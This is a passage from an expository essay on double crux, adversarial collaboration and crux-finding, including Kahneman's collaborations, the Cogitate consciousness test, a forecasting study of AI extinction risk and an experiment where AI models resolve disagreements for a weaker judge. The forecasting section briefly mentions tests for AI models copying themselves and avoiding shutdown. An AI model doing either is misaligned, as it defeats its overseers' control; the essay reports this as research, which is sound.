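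A clearer advantage of having no judge is that Alice and Bob have less reason to choose claims that appeal to a third person's intuitions. The facilitator asks what would change their minds and never has to decide whether tea causes cancer.

### How often people find one

According to one writer on the method, CFAR instructors said they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, although it sometimes took more than five hours. That record is impressive if the cruxes were real, but two people who are tired after five hours have a good reason to accept something that only resembles a crux.

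A critic raised a similar worry with Sabien, that a student and an admired teacher, both eager for the technique to work, might invent a crux and count it as a success. Sabien found this plausible, but said he had tried to allow for it. His impression was that perhaps a third of the time, a single consideration carried 60–90% of the weight behind a belief. He had also sometimes resolved a supposed crux and found that his conclusion didn't change as he had expected.

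Another critic started from Sabien's estimate that each person has a crux a third of the time. If the two are independent, both people have one in about $1/3 \times 1/3 \approx 11\%$ of disputes. The two cruxes also have to match, so the critic guessed that a double crux exists in no more than about 5% of disputes. Sabien replied that this sounded about right. Some years earlier, he had written that he would lean towards dropping the method if people could find double cruxes in only 10–25% of disagreements.

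Tyre disagrees, writing in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that most disagreements contain a double crux, even if it is hard to identify. Data from a CFAR staff member fall in between, with about half of participants finding one.

These figures probably don't measure the same thing. Tyre thinks the method works best when two people have to make a practical decision together, and he has mostly seen it succeed among colleagues who share many goals. Colleagues who agree about what they want may well have only one factual point left to dispute. People also differ in what they count as a crux. Tyre allows a crux to combine several claims, all of which would have to change before the conclusion did, and people will find cruxes more often under that definition than under one that requires a single simple claim.

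A crux can also satisfy the definition without being much use. After practising Tyre's four moves, one participant reported a dispute about whether advertising does more harm than good. The double crux was how bad advertising's harmful effects are, which seemed to restate the original question.

A reader of *The Basic Double Crux pattern* raised a subtler problem. Bob might oppose uniforms because he thinks they don't reduce bullying. He might instead doubt that they reduce bullying because he already opposed them, or hold both opinions because of something else, such as a general distrust of school rules. In all three cases he might say that evidence about bullying would change his mind, but only in the first is his belief about bullying the reason for his view. In the other two, the if-then statements may still be true, but an overseer would be wrong to read them as an account of where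 the disagreement came from.

### Lewis's criticism

Gregory Lewis made the most detailed case against the method in *Contra double crux* (2017). He argues that reasonable people's views on difficult questions usually rest on many considerations, so losing one seldom changes the conclusion. In his example, an atheist who came to think that the argument from evil fails would probably remain an atheist for other reasons, and a believer who came to accept the argument might go on believing.

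A claim may also be a crux for only one of the two people. Lewis had bet money against his friend Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost. But he thought Shulman might lose and still have a generally favourable view of the institute, because Shulman's opinion could depend on other evidence.

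Later in the exchange, Lewis proposed a test. Suppose someone is 90% confident that raising taxes is bad and names as a crux that it would cause a recession, but is only 60% confident that it would. If raising taxes could be bad only if it caused a recession, there would be at least a 40% chance that it was not bad. So nobody should hold a belief more confidently than its weakest crux. Lewis predicted that at least a quarter of the cruxes named by people who knew the method would break this rule, and offered to bet on it.

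His rule is too strict for the usual definition of a crux, which requires only that the person would change their mind. Say that this means falling below 50% confidence. The person's confidence in $A$ is

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B).$$

If $P(B) = 0.6$ and $P(A \mid \neg B)$ is below 0.5, then $P(A)$ must be below $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. The person who is 90% confident still fails the check, because that confidence requires at least a 75% chance that taxes are bad even without a recession. The recession is one of their reasons, perhaps an important one, but it is not a crux. The check needs only two probabilities, so an overseer could also run it on AI debaters.

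Lewis also feared that looking for cruxes could make people's reasoning worse. If experts on a question weigh many considerations and Alice finds that her view depends on just one, she may be giving it too much weight and should find out what she has missed. If Bob makes the same mistake, they will see finding a double crux as a success, and may then settle it and agree on the wrong answer.

He preferred a method he had seen very good philosophers use. Both sides offer their strongest considerations and rank them by how much each could change someone's confidence. They discuss them in that order, and move on when another topic looks more promising. A utilitarian and a deontologist arguing about euthanasia will often recognise that their moral theories are a double crux. They set the theories aside, because neither expects a conversation to change the other's mind about something so entrenched,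 and look for points on which one of them might be persuaded.

This seems a good approach for changing people's minds, but it would leave out what matters most to an overseer who wants to know where two positions diverge. The philosophers know where they disagree before they start, and they don't need to mention it because they know each other's theories. An overseer who reads only the arguments they chose to have might think the dispute was about something smaller.

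### The replies

Tyre accepted much of this, including the point that a crux may belong to only one person, but he thought Lewis underestimated how often many considerations depend on a single one. Tyre has many reasons to believe that objects near him accelerate downwards at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and his own school experiments. If he learned that he was on the Moon, those reasons would all still be correct but would stop mattering. He thinks that in many stubborn disagreements, the two people accept the same evidence but disagree, without noticing, about which of it applies.

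He also argues from probability. If 50 separate considerations went into a judgement, it would be strange for most of them to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob, unless something connected them. Whatever connects them is the crux. This argument works for two people picked at random, but two people in a dispute are not a random pair. Among many people who weigh 50 things slightly differently, some pairs will end up far apart by chance, and those are the pairs who argue.

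Sabien's main reply was that Lewis had set the wrong standard. A class of an hour or two can't turn people into first-rate philosophers, but it might give them a fraction of the skill. He compared double crux to an experiment on breathing. People breathe oddly if they know their breathing is being studied, so the experimenter gives them sums to do. Similarly, telling people to be curious and open-minded has little effect, but telling them to look for a crux gets them to behave that way without trying.

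On this account, looking for a double crux helps even when the two people don't have one, because each has to work out what their belief rests on and listen for whatever might change it. Sabien said that by the time he accepted the 5% estimate, CFAR had come to care more about this spirit than about following the technique exactly. Tyre thinks the most valuable thing the class teaches may be the word "crux" itself, because it lets people say mid-argument whether a point is a crux for them.

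These replies defend the method as a way to have better conversations, but they also support part of Lewis's case, since he had argued that the benefits come from the good habits and the crux adds nothing. Better conversations also help an overseer less than they help Alice and Bob. If Alice and Bob find no crux, they may still have learned to listen, but an overseer reading the transcript still doesn't know where their positions diverge.

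### Testimonials and tests

Most of the evidence for double crux comes from people who have taught or learned it. Sabien pointed out that CFAR had taught several hundred people and had kept the technique when it dropped others. Lewis answered that such reports would probably look much the same if the method did nothing, since the instructors had invented it and some participants had paid more than a thousand dollars and enjoyed the company. He added that complementary medicine can produce far more satisfied customers, even with treatments that fail in proper trials. According to *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, the technique had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR, possibly because it is hard to learn without personal teaching.

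The closest thing to a controlled test was an informal comparison that Sabien described in his reply to Lewis. At one workshop, two instructors taught double crux to half the group, and Sabien talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong and what makes them go well. The half that learned double crux then did noticeably better at resolving intellectual disagreements. Sabien gave no numbers and did not say how CFAR divided the group or who judged the results. In the handbook version, he describes the technique as having "yet to receive formal study".

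Even taken at face value, the comparison doesn't show that looking for cruxes helped. Sabien himself noticed that nobody had told the second group to turn their disagreements into specific predictions. Tyre attributes about 60% of the power of double crux to being specific, and estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people are specific. In a fairer test, the experimenters would tell both groups to be specific and only one to look for cruxes. To find out whether people had located their disagreements, they could later give them the answer to the supposed crux and see who changed their mind.

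### When the crux is a feeling

Sabien advises people to talk about what they could observe in the world instead of how things feel or what is good or bad. He considers "uniforms make students feel better about themselves" a start, but too vague. A reader suggested that feelings often lead straight to the crux. Someone who says this about uniforms may think they would have been happier at school if everyone had dressed alike, while someone else may remember a uniform as a humiliation. They can then ask whose experience is more typical, which is a question of fact. They can also ask whether one kind of experience should count for more, which may not be a question of fact.

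Tyre goes further and thinks double crux suits strong gut reactions best. He says people can use it even on intuitions they don't trust. For example, two people who know little economics can look for the crux between their hunches about open borders, even though both would want to read the research before deciding anything. When someone can't explain an intuition, Tyre suggests testing it on many examples and varying the details until they can tell what triggers it. This is close to comparing matched cases, and it can show what an intuition responds to but not whether the intuition is right.

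The hardest part may be getting people to imagine that they are wrong. One commenter doubted that anyone, "you and me included", can seriously suppose that a core belief is false during a single conversation. Most people, the commenter argued, would just repeat that vaccines don't cause autism if asked to suppose that they did. Tyre agreed that this was a difficulty, but thought people often resist because the question conflates two things.

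Tyre gave an example from a conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests. He wanted to know whether the other person would view the protests differently if the leaders were mistaken about how to bring about change, but the conversation twice drifted away from the question. When he pointed this out and asked why, they discovered that the person had two separate concerns. One was whether the protests would achieve their aims. The other was that it would be wrong to tell people to keep quiet about pain they had endured for decades, whether or not speaking out achieved anything. A mistake by the leaders affected only the first concern, so it was not a crux. The second was a moral conviction that might not have appeared in a list of arguments.

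Tyre also thinks disagreements rarely come down to fundamental values. In his experience, people can often treat a value like a belief, because some observation would usually, at least in principle, lead them to give it up. He doesn't claim this always works. His experience comes largely from people who sought help with their disagreements and had hours to spend on them, so it may not apply to disputes about pigs in medical experiments.

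Alice and Bob's dispute over the care home's robot would test the limits of double crux. They could agree that the home should take the robot away if it is bad for the resident to be happily mistaken, and that otherwise she may keep it. By Sabien's standard, they would have succeeded. In the fifth step, they would look for a crux beneath the claim that being happily mistaken is bad for her, and they might not find one. But Tyre's ideal case for double crux is a decision that two people have to make together, and the home would still have to decide about the robot. Alice and Bob would know what the home should do if either of them were right, but not what it should do while they disagree.

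## Adversarial collaboration between opponents

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that their dispute about school uniforms depends on whether uniforms reduce bullying. A school tries uniforms for a year, and bullying doesn't fall. Alice, who supports uniforms, may now say that the teachers never enforced the rule, or that a year was too short. She may be right, but she probably wouldn't have raised either point if bullying had fallen. Before people know a result, they find it easier to agree that it would change their minds.

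Adversarial collaboration is joint research by opponents who agree in advance on a test of their disagreement. As in double crux, both sides must say what would change their minds, but here they also put this on record and run the test, often with a third person in charge.

### An arbiter and a written record

The best-known protocol comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Kahneman drafted it, and the three psychologists revised it after trying it on their own dispute. They presented the method as new but soon published an erratum saying that Edwin Locke had worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

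Under the protocol, a scientist who is tempted to attack a rival's paper considers proposing joint research instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a colleague they trust to act as arbiter. They then design a first study together. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least a little, and says beforehand how it would interpret an unfavorable result. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody misremembers it later. If one side doubts the other's unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.

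Both sides also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose one more experiment, since people often think of a better test after seeing a result they dislike. They publish a single article, with separate discussions if they still disagree, and the arbiter limits their length. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Everyone works to agreed deadlines, and the arbiter decides where to publish if the two sides disagree.

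The judge in a debate says who is right, while an arbiter only decides how to run the test, so the arbiter's own intuitions have less influence on the outcome. The written predictions resemble the saved copies of a debater that an opponent can question later, because both preserve what someone thought before they knew where the argument would lead. Unlike a saved copy, though, a written prediction can't answer new questions and covers only the results that somebody foresaw.

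### What "and" means

Mellers and colleagues tested the protocol on a famous puzzle about a woman named Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect, and Kahneman and Tversky argued that people make it because they judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group and mistake resemblance for probability.

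Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" led participants to give a higher number for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are either one or the other. If participants read the phrase about Linda in the same way, they are right to give it a higher number. He asked students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description, giving each description to a different group of 30. The average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". A third group saw "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", and its average was 125. About the version with "and", 30% of the students who saw it asked what it meant.

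Kahneman replied that "who are" gave participants a strong hint, so he too expected no conjunction effect with that wording. He and Hertwig disagreed about a third version, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig thought this wording removed the ambiguity and would therefore remove the effect. Kahneman accepted it as a fair test but predicted that the effect would remain.

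Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In the first experiment they also estimated an unrelated "filler" category, high school teachers. These are the average estimates:

| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
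| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

With one filler, "and are" produced as large an effect as "and", as Kahneman had predicted. But "who are" also produced an effect, which neither man had expected. Agreement between opponents therefore doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, and this also applies to claims that two debaters concede. A second story, about a man named James, showed no conjunction effect with any wording.

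Hertwig removed the filler in his extra experiment. The effect disappeared with "and are" and "who are" but remained with "and", as he had predicted for the first experiment. Kahneman wrote that the result came as a complete surprise. In his own extra experiment, he added five fillers and asked participants to rank all the categories first, and the effect with "and are" came back.

The two opponents had found a new disagreement. Both accepted that participants are more likely to make the mistake when they compare a description with other categories, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that comparing categories makes people picture a typical feminist bank teller, while a single description makes them read more carefully. He considered Hertwig's explanation, ambiguity, "conclusively rejected" in the first and third experiments. Hertwig agreed that ambiguity had mattered less there,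 but he thought it explained the second experiment well and might still play a subtler part in the others. He conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override the habit of judging by resemblance.

The collaboration's list of further tests, with predictions, was more useful than the two closing statements, which on their own might suggest to an outsider that little had changed. Kahneman expected the effect with "and are" to return, even without fillers, if participants were thinking about something else. He also suggested asking them to mark on a diagram how they had understood "and", which would test the original question directly.

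Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) reported a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed. The replication found the conjunction effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for the idea that ambiguity causes it. These results favour Kahneman on the question that started the argument.

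### When to trust an expert's hunch

Kahneman and Gary Klein had neither an arbiter nor a joint experiment in their dispute. Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions without comparing options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if it seemed likely to work. Kahneman's formative experience was interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Learning this did not reduce his confidence in the next one.

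Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe several years of trying to work out where they differed. They had expected to disagree about many things and found that they agreed most of the time. The question of whether to trust expert intuition had been too general, and each had been answering it with different experts in mind. They narrowed it to two conditions:

1. The environment has to be regular enough to provide reliable cues. A burning building probably gives some sign that it is about to collapse. There is unlikely to be public information that predicts how a share will perform, because the price would already reflect it.
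2. The expert has to have had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A nurse who has cared for many sick newborn babies may sense an infection before the blood test comes back, and the test then tells her whether she was right.

Feedback has to be accurate as well as quick. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

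The same person can meet both conditions for one task and fail them for another. An auditor may be very good at judging unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud. The auditor's confidence is little help in distinguishing the two, since people can't tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes from skill.

The two men still had different hunches about how often intuition goes wrong. Both accepted a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgements, mostly in psychology and medicine, with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. But when an organisation resisted using a formula, Kahneman tended to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw a reason to doubt the value of formulas. They described their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts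 exposed, while Klein enjoyed hearing about bureaucratic procedures that failed.

Kahneman and Klein's collaboration gives outsiders the most practical result of any case in this field. Someone who has never read either man's research can ask of a particular hunch whether the environment is regular and whether the expert has had good feedback. The result is less secure as a settlement between the two schools of research, because Kahneman and Klein were unusually willing participants and say that their colleagues tend to reinforce their differences.

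Their conditions also help with the care home case. Suppose a nurse feels that the resident will be upset when she notices that her robot animal never eats. The nurse has watched many residents make similar discoveries, so her hunch may well reflect skill. Bob's intuition that it is bad to be happily mistaken has not been tested in this way, because nothing that happened to an earlier resident could have shown him that it was wrong.

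Kahneman and Klein were writing about judgements that have outcomes, so a moral intuition can fail their test without being false. But Bob can't defend his intuition as a fire commander could, by pointing to years of correction. An overseer who wants to treat it as evidence, and to say that such intuitions are right 70% of the time, would need another source for that figure.

### Two theories of consciousness

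A much larger collaboration, Cogitate, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcast.

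Supporters of both theories helped to design the test reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, who proposed IIT, are co-authors. Before anyone collected data, the two sides and a group of neutral researchers registered the predictions, the conditions for passing or failing each one, and what every outcome would mean. The plan appeared two years before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

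The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for a few targets, so most of the images did not matter to their task. The researchers measured brain activity in 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which is good at showing where activity occurs, and in another 102 with magnetoencephalography, which is good at showing when it occurs. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. For the first two groups, the researchers developed their analysis on a third of the data and then ran it on the rest.

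| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Kind of image in both places, the way a face was turned almost only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back continues throughout | Ignition at the front when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active, but the front responded only at the start |
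| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and more specialised areas, briefly | Neither pattern on the agreed measure |

For GNWT, the most serious failure was the missing second ignition. A person's experience plainly changes when an image disappears, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues don't think their instruments were too weak, because the front responded strongly when the same images appeared and other areas of the brain responded when they disappeared. Another problem for the theory was that the front held little or no information about which face a person saw or which way it was turned, although the participants could see both.

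IIT predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasted, but they synchronised only briefly. This test was less conclusive because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas that mattered most, compared with 472 at the front. Using a second measure that they had not registered for this test, the researchers found brief connections between the front and the specialised areas, roughly as GNWT had predicted.

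The registered criteria were generous. A theory could pass by succeeding with any one feature of the images, and IIT passed the second test even though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. When opponents agree on criteria in advance, they avoid arguing about whether a theory has passed, but they can still disagree about how strongly passing supports it.

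The failed predictions also concerned claims that each side could give up. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core and a proposal about where in the brain it operates, and the experiment could test only the proposal. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could respond to bad results by moving the process to another part of the brain and keeping the core. A failed prediction was therefore a crux for the claim about the brain but not for the theory. The registered plan had already marked one of IIT's predictions as non-critical.

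The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They published their interpretation together with separate responses from the two sides. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of GNWT have also published their own reading of the same data. In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a consciousness researcher describes the wider debate between the camps as sometimes acrimonious, with a low point in 2023. Some researchers from the two camps still work together. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan a new test in monkeys and mice. Their co-authors include Tononi and Christof Koch, who support IIT, and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop GNWT.

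The collaboration settled several narrow questions about the brain but left the main dispute open. Outsiders gained more than they would have from another paper by one of the camps. They can see which predictions failed under rules that both sides had accepted, and they can reanalyse the recordings, some of which appear in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. They can also apply the results to other theories. For example, GNWT has difficulty explaining why the prefrontal cortex held so little information about what people saw, and so do some rival theories in which that region supplies the content of visual experience.

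### Forecasting a catastrophe

Both of those experiments could produce a result within the participants' careers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried the method on a question that may stay open until 2100. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*.

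In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The 11 "sceptics" were two experts in relevant fields and nine superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

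The participants read, wrote forecasts and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even this small change may have had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate.

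The institute asked participants to look for cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030. One of the best for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A demonstration like that would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

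Otherwise, the two groups' strongest cruxes differed. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An answer that would change one group's views would often leave the other's unchanged. The much-discussed economic effects of AI over the next few years were not a strong crux for either group.

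Another question that both groups found very informative was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because people would expect peers who changed their minds to have learned something important. An outsider can learn from such a crux whom the participants trust, but not what the peers would have learned.

### Two ways to measure a crux

The institute scored every candidate crux on two measures. It calls the first the value of information, meaning how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. (In decision theory, the term usually refers to how much better a person expects a decision to turn out if they get the answer first.)

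Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a probability of $p$ and thinks that the answer to the crux will be yes with probability $q$. They would change their forecast to $p_1$ after a yes and to $p_0$ after a no. A standard formula from information theory fits the institute's published examples:

$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - \big[q\,H(p_1) + (1-q)\,H(p_0)\big]$$

Here $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the person's uncertainty in bits. It is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 when the person is certain.

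In one of those examples, a concerned participant gives the catastrophe a 25% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the crux resolves yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.811 bits now, and she expects it to be $0.2 \times 0.335 + 0.8 \times 0.878 = 0.769$ bits afterwards, so the value of information is 0.042 bits. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. In the matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, which makes the crux about 9% as informative. At least half the participants in each group had a crux that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

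The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If $A$ and $B$ mark their forecasts, it can be written as

$$\text{VOD} = |p^A - p^B| - \big[q\,|p^A_1 - p^B_1| + (1-q)\,|p^A_0 - p^B_0|\big].$$

The two people may disagree about $q$, and a fair compromise is to take the average of their figures.

An invented sceptic, Bob, gives the catastrophe a 1% chance. He thinks Alice's good news is 60% likely, and he would move to 0.4% after good news and 1.9% after bad. The average of their figures for $q$ is 40%. They are 24 points apart now, and would be 5.8 points apart after good news and 27.8 after bad. The expected gap is $0.4 \times 5.8 + 0.6 \times 27.8 = 19$ points, so the value of discrimination is 5 points, about a fifth of their current disagreement.

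If Bob had agreed with Alice that the good news was only 20% likely, and still gave the catastrophe a 1% chance, the expected gap would have stayed at exactly 24 points. Each person's present forecast is the average of the forecasts they expect to have later. So if they agree on how likely each answer is, and Alice would stay above Bob either way, they should expect the gap to stay the same. A question can therefore be very informative for both of them without narrowing the expected gap. They also need to disagree about the answer, which is why the definition of a double crux includes that condition.

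With the averaged $q$, the calculation reduces to half their disagreement about the crux, multiplied by the combined distance between each person's two possible forecasts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 \times (23.5 + 1.5) = 5.$$

Alice contributes nearly all of the 5 points. Bob contributes only 0.3, even though his forecast would be almost five times as high after bad news as after good news. A gap measured in percentage points mostly reflects whether the concerned side changes its mind, so an overseer who cares whether the sceptics change theirs should also look at ratios.

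The institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, since otherwise they would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this isn't strictly true, but it requires them to disagree by 40 points about something they would soon find out, and Alice to be ready to cut her forecast by three quarters. Among real participants, one of the best cruxes found closed about 5% of the gap.

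### Different starting points

Most of the disagreement must come from something other than events before 2030. The institute says the groups disagreed mainly about four things: how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Four moderate differences can multiply into a very large gap. The concerned group's final median is about 167 times the sceptics'. If a catastrophe required all four things to go wrong, and the groups differed equally on each, their estimates for each would differ by a factor of only 3.6. If the concerned group then adopted the sceptics' estimate for one of the four, its median would fall from 20% to about 5.6%, still 46 times the sceptics' figure.

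The institute also found underlying differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future.

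These starting points resemble the framework propositions that Fogelin saw behind deep disagreements, but they can be partly tested. The institute proposes investigating whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make more or less accurate forecasts. Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, when researchers will be able to see which group predicted the near future better. The institute leaves open how much that result should increase trust in the same group's forecasts about 2100. Kahneman and Klein would discourage such trust, since they think experts learn almost nothing from experience with long-term political forecasting.

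The groups were closer on the risk, over the next thousand years, of a wider range of disasters that included a very large fall in population or in human well-being. The median sceptic put this risk at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

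The thousand-year question changed both the period and the list of disasters, so we can't tell which change brought the groups together, or conclude that the dispute is mostly about timing. Some of the 405-year difference may also come from how participants interpreted the question. One commenter on the institute's post asked whether AI would count as the main force if people followed the advice of AI systems that truly represented their interests. Two participants who pictured the same future could give different dates if they disagreed about whether it would.

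The collaboration gives outsiders little help in deciding whose forecast to believe, but it may be more useful to someone deciding what to do about AI, because people with different forecasts can still agree on policy. Several sceptics considered their own low figures worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. For that participant, the difference in forecasts that the two groups had discussed for eight weeks didn't change what governments should do.

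## Experiments in which AI models look for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute's study had only 22 participants, who spent eight weeks looking for cruxes. AI models can debate hundreds of questions in a day, so researchers can count how often looking for cruxes helps. Most of the experiments so far use questions whose answers are known or soon will be.

### Two models that may change their minds

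Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted double crux for AI models that know more than the judge. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Two models answer the same multiple-choice question separately, each giving four or five steps of reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every conflict between the two. For each conflict, it says whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is, or neither.
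3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads both final positions and learns whether the models agree. It can accept a shared answer or overrule it, and if there are still two answers, it chooses between them.

In the debates that served as a comparison, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds.

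The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three collections that are hard even for specialists. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one of them was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 supplied 367 of these, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking supplied the other 253. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, Claude Sonnet 4 from a year later, and the other two from autumn 2025, so none of them was new by October 2026. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker. These are their average accuracies, in per cent:

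| Help for the judge | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate advice from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Collaborative procedure | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| *Stronger model's first answer, without a judge* | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. The collaborative procedure beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of question set, pair and judge, and in 8 of those the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

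The last row shows that an overseer who skipped the discussion and always took the stronger model's answer would have done slightly better on average than one who used the discussion. But the overseer would need to know which model is stronger, and the discussion did beat this strategy for GLM and Kimi. Jiang and colleagues also tried a balanced sample in which each model was right about half the time, so always following one model would do no better than a coin toss. On this sample, the procedure beat debate in 11 of the 12 combinations and led the judge to the right answer more than half the time in nine. So the discussion probably helps, at least when nobody knows which model to trust.

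It is less clear that looking for cruxes caused the improvement. Unlike debaters, the models in the collaborative procedure listed their conflicts and could change their answers. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a version in which models could change their answers without listing conflicts. They also asked the models for every conflict and never checked whether a listed conflict was a crux.

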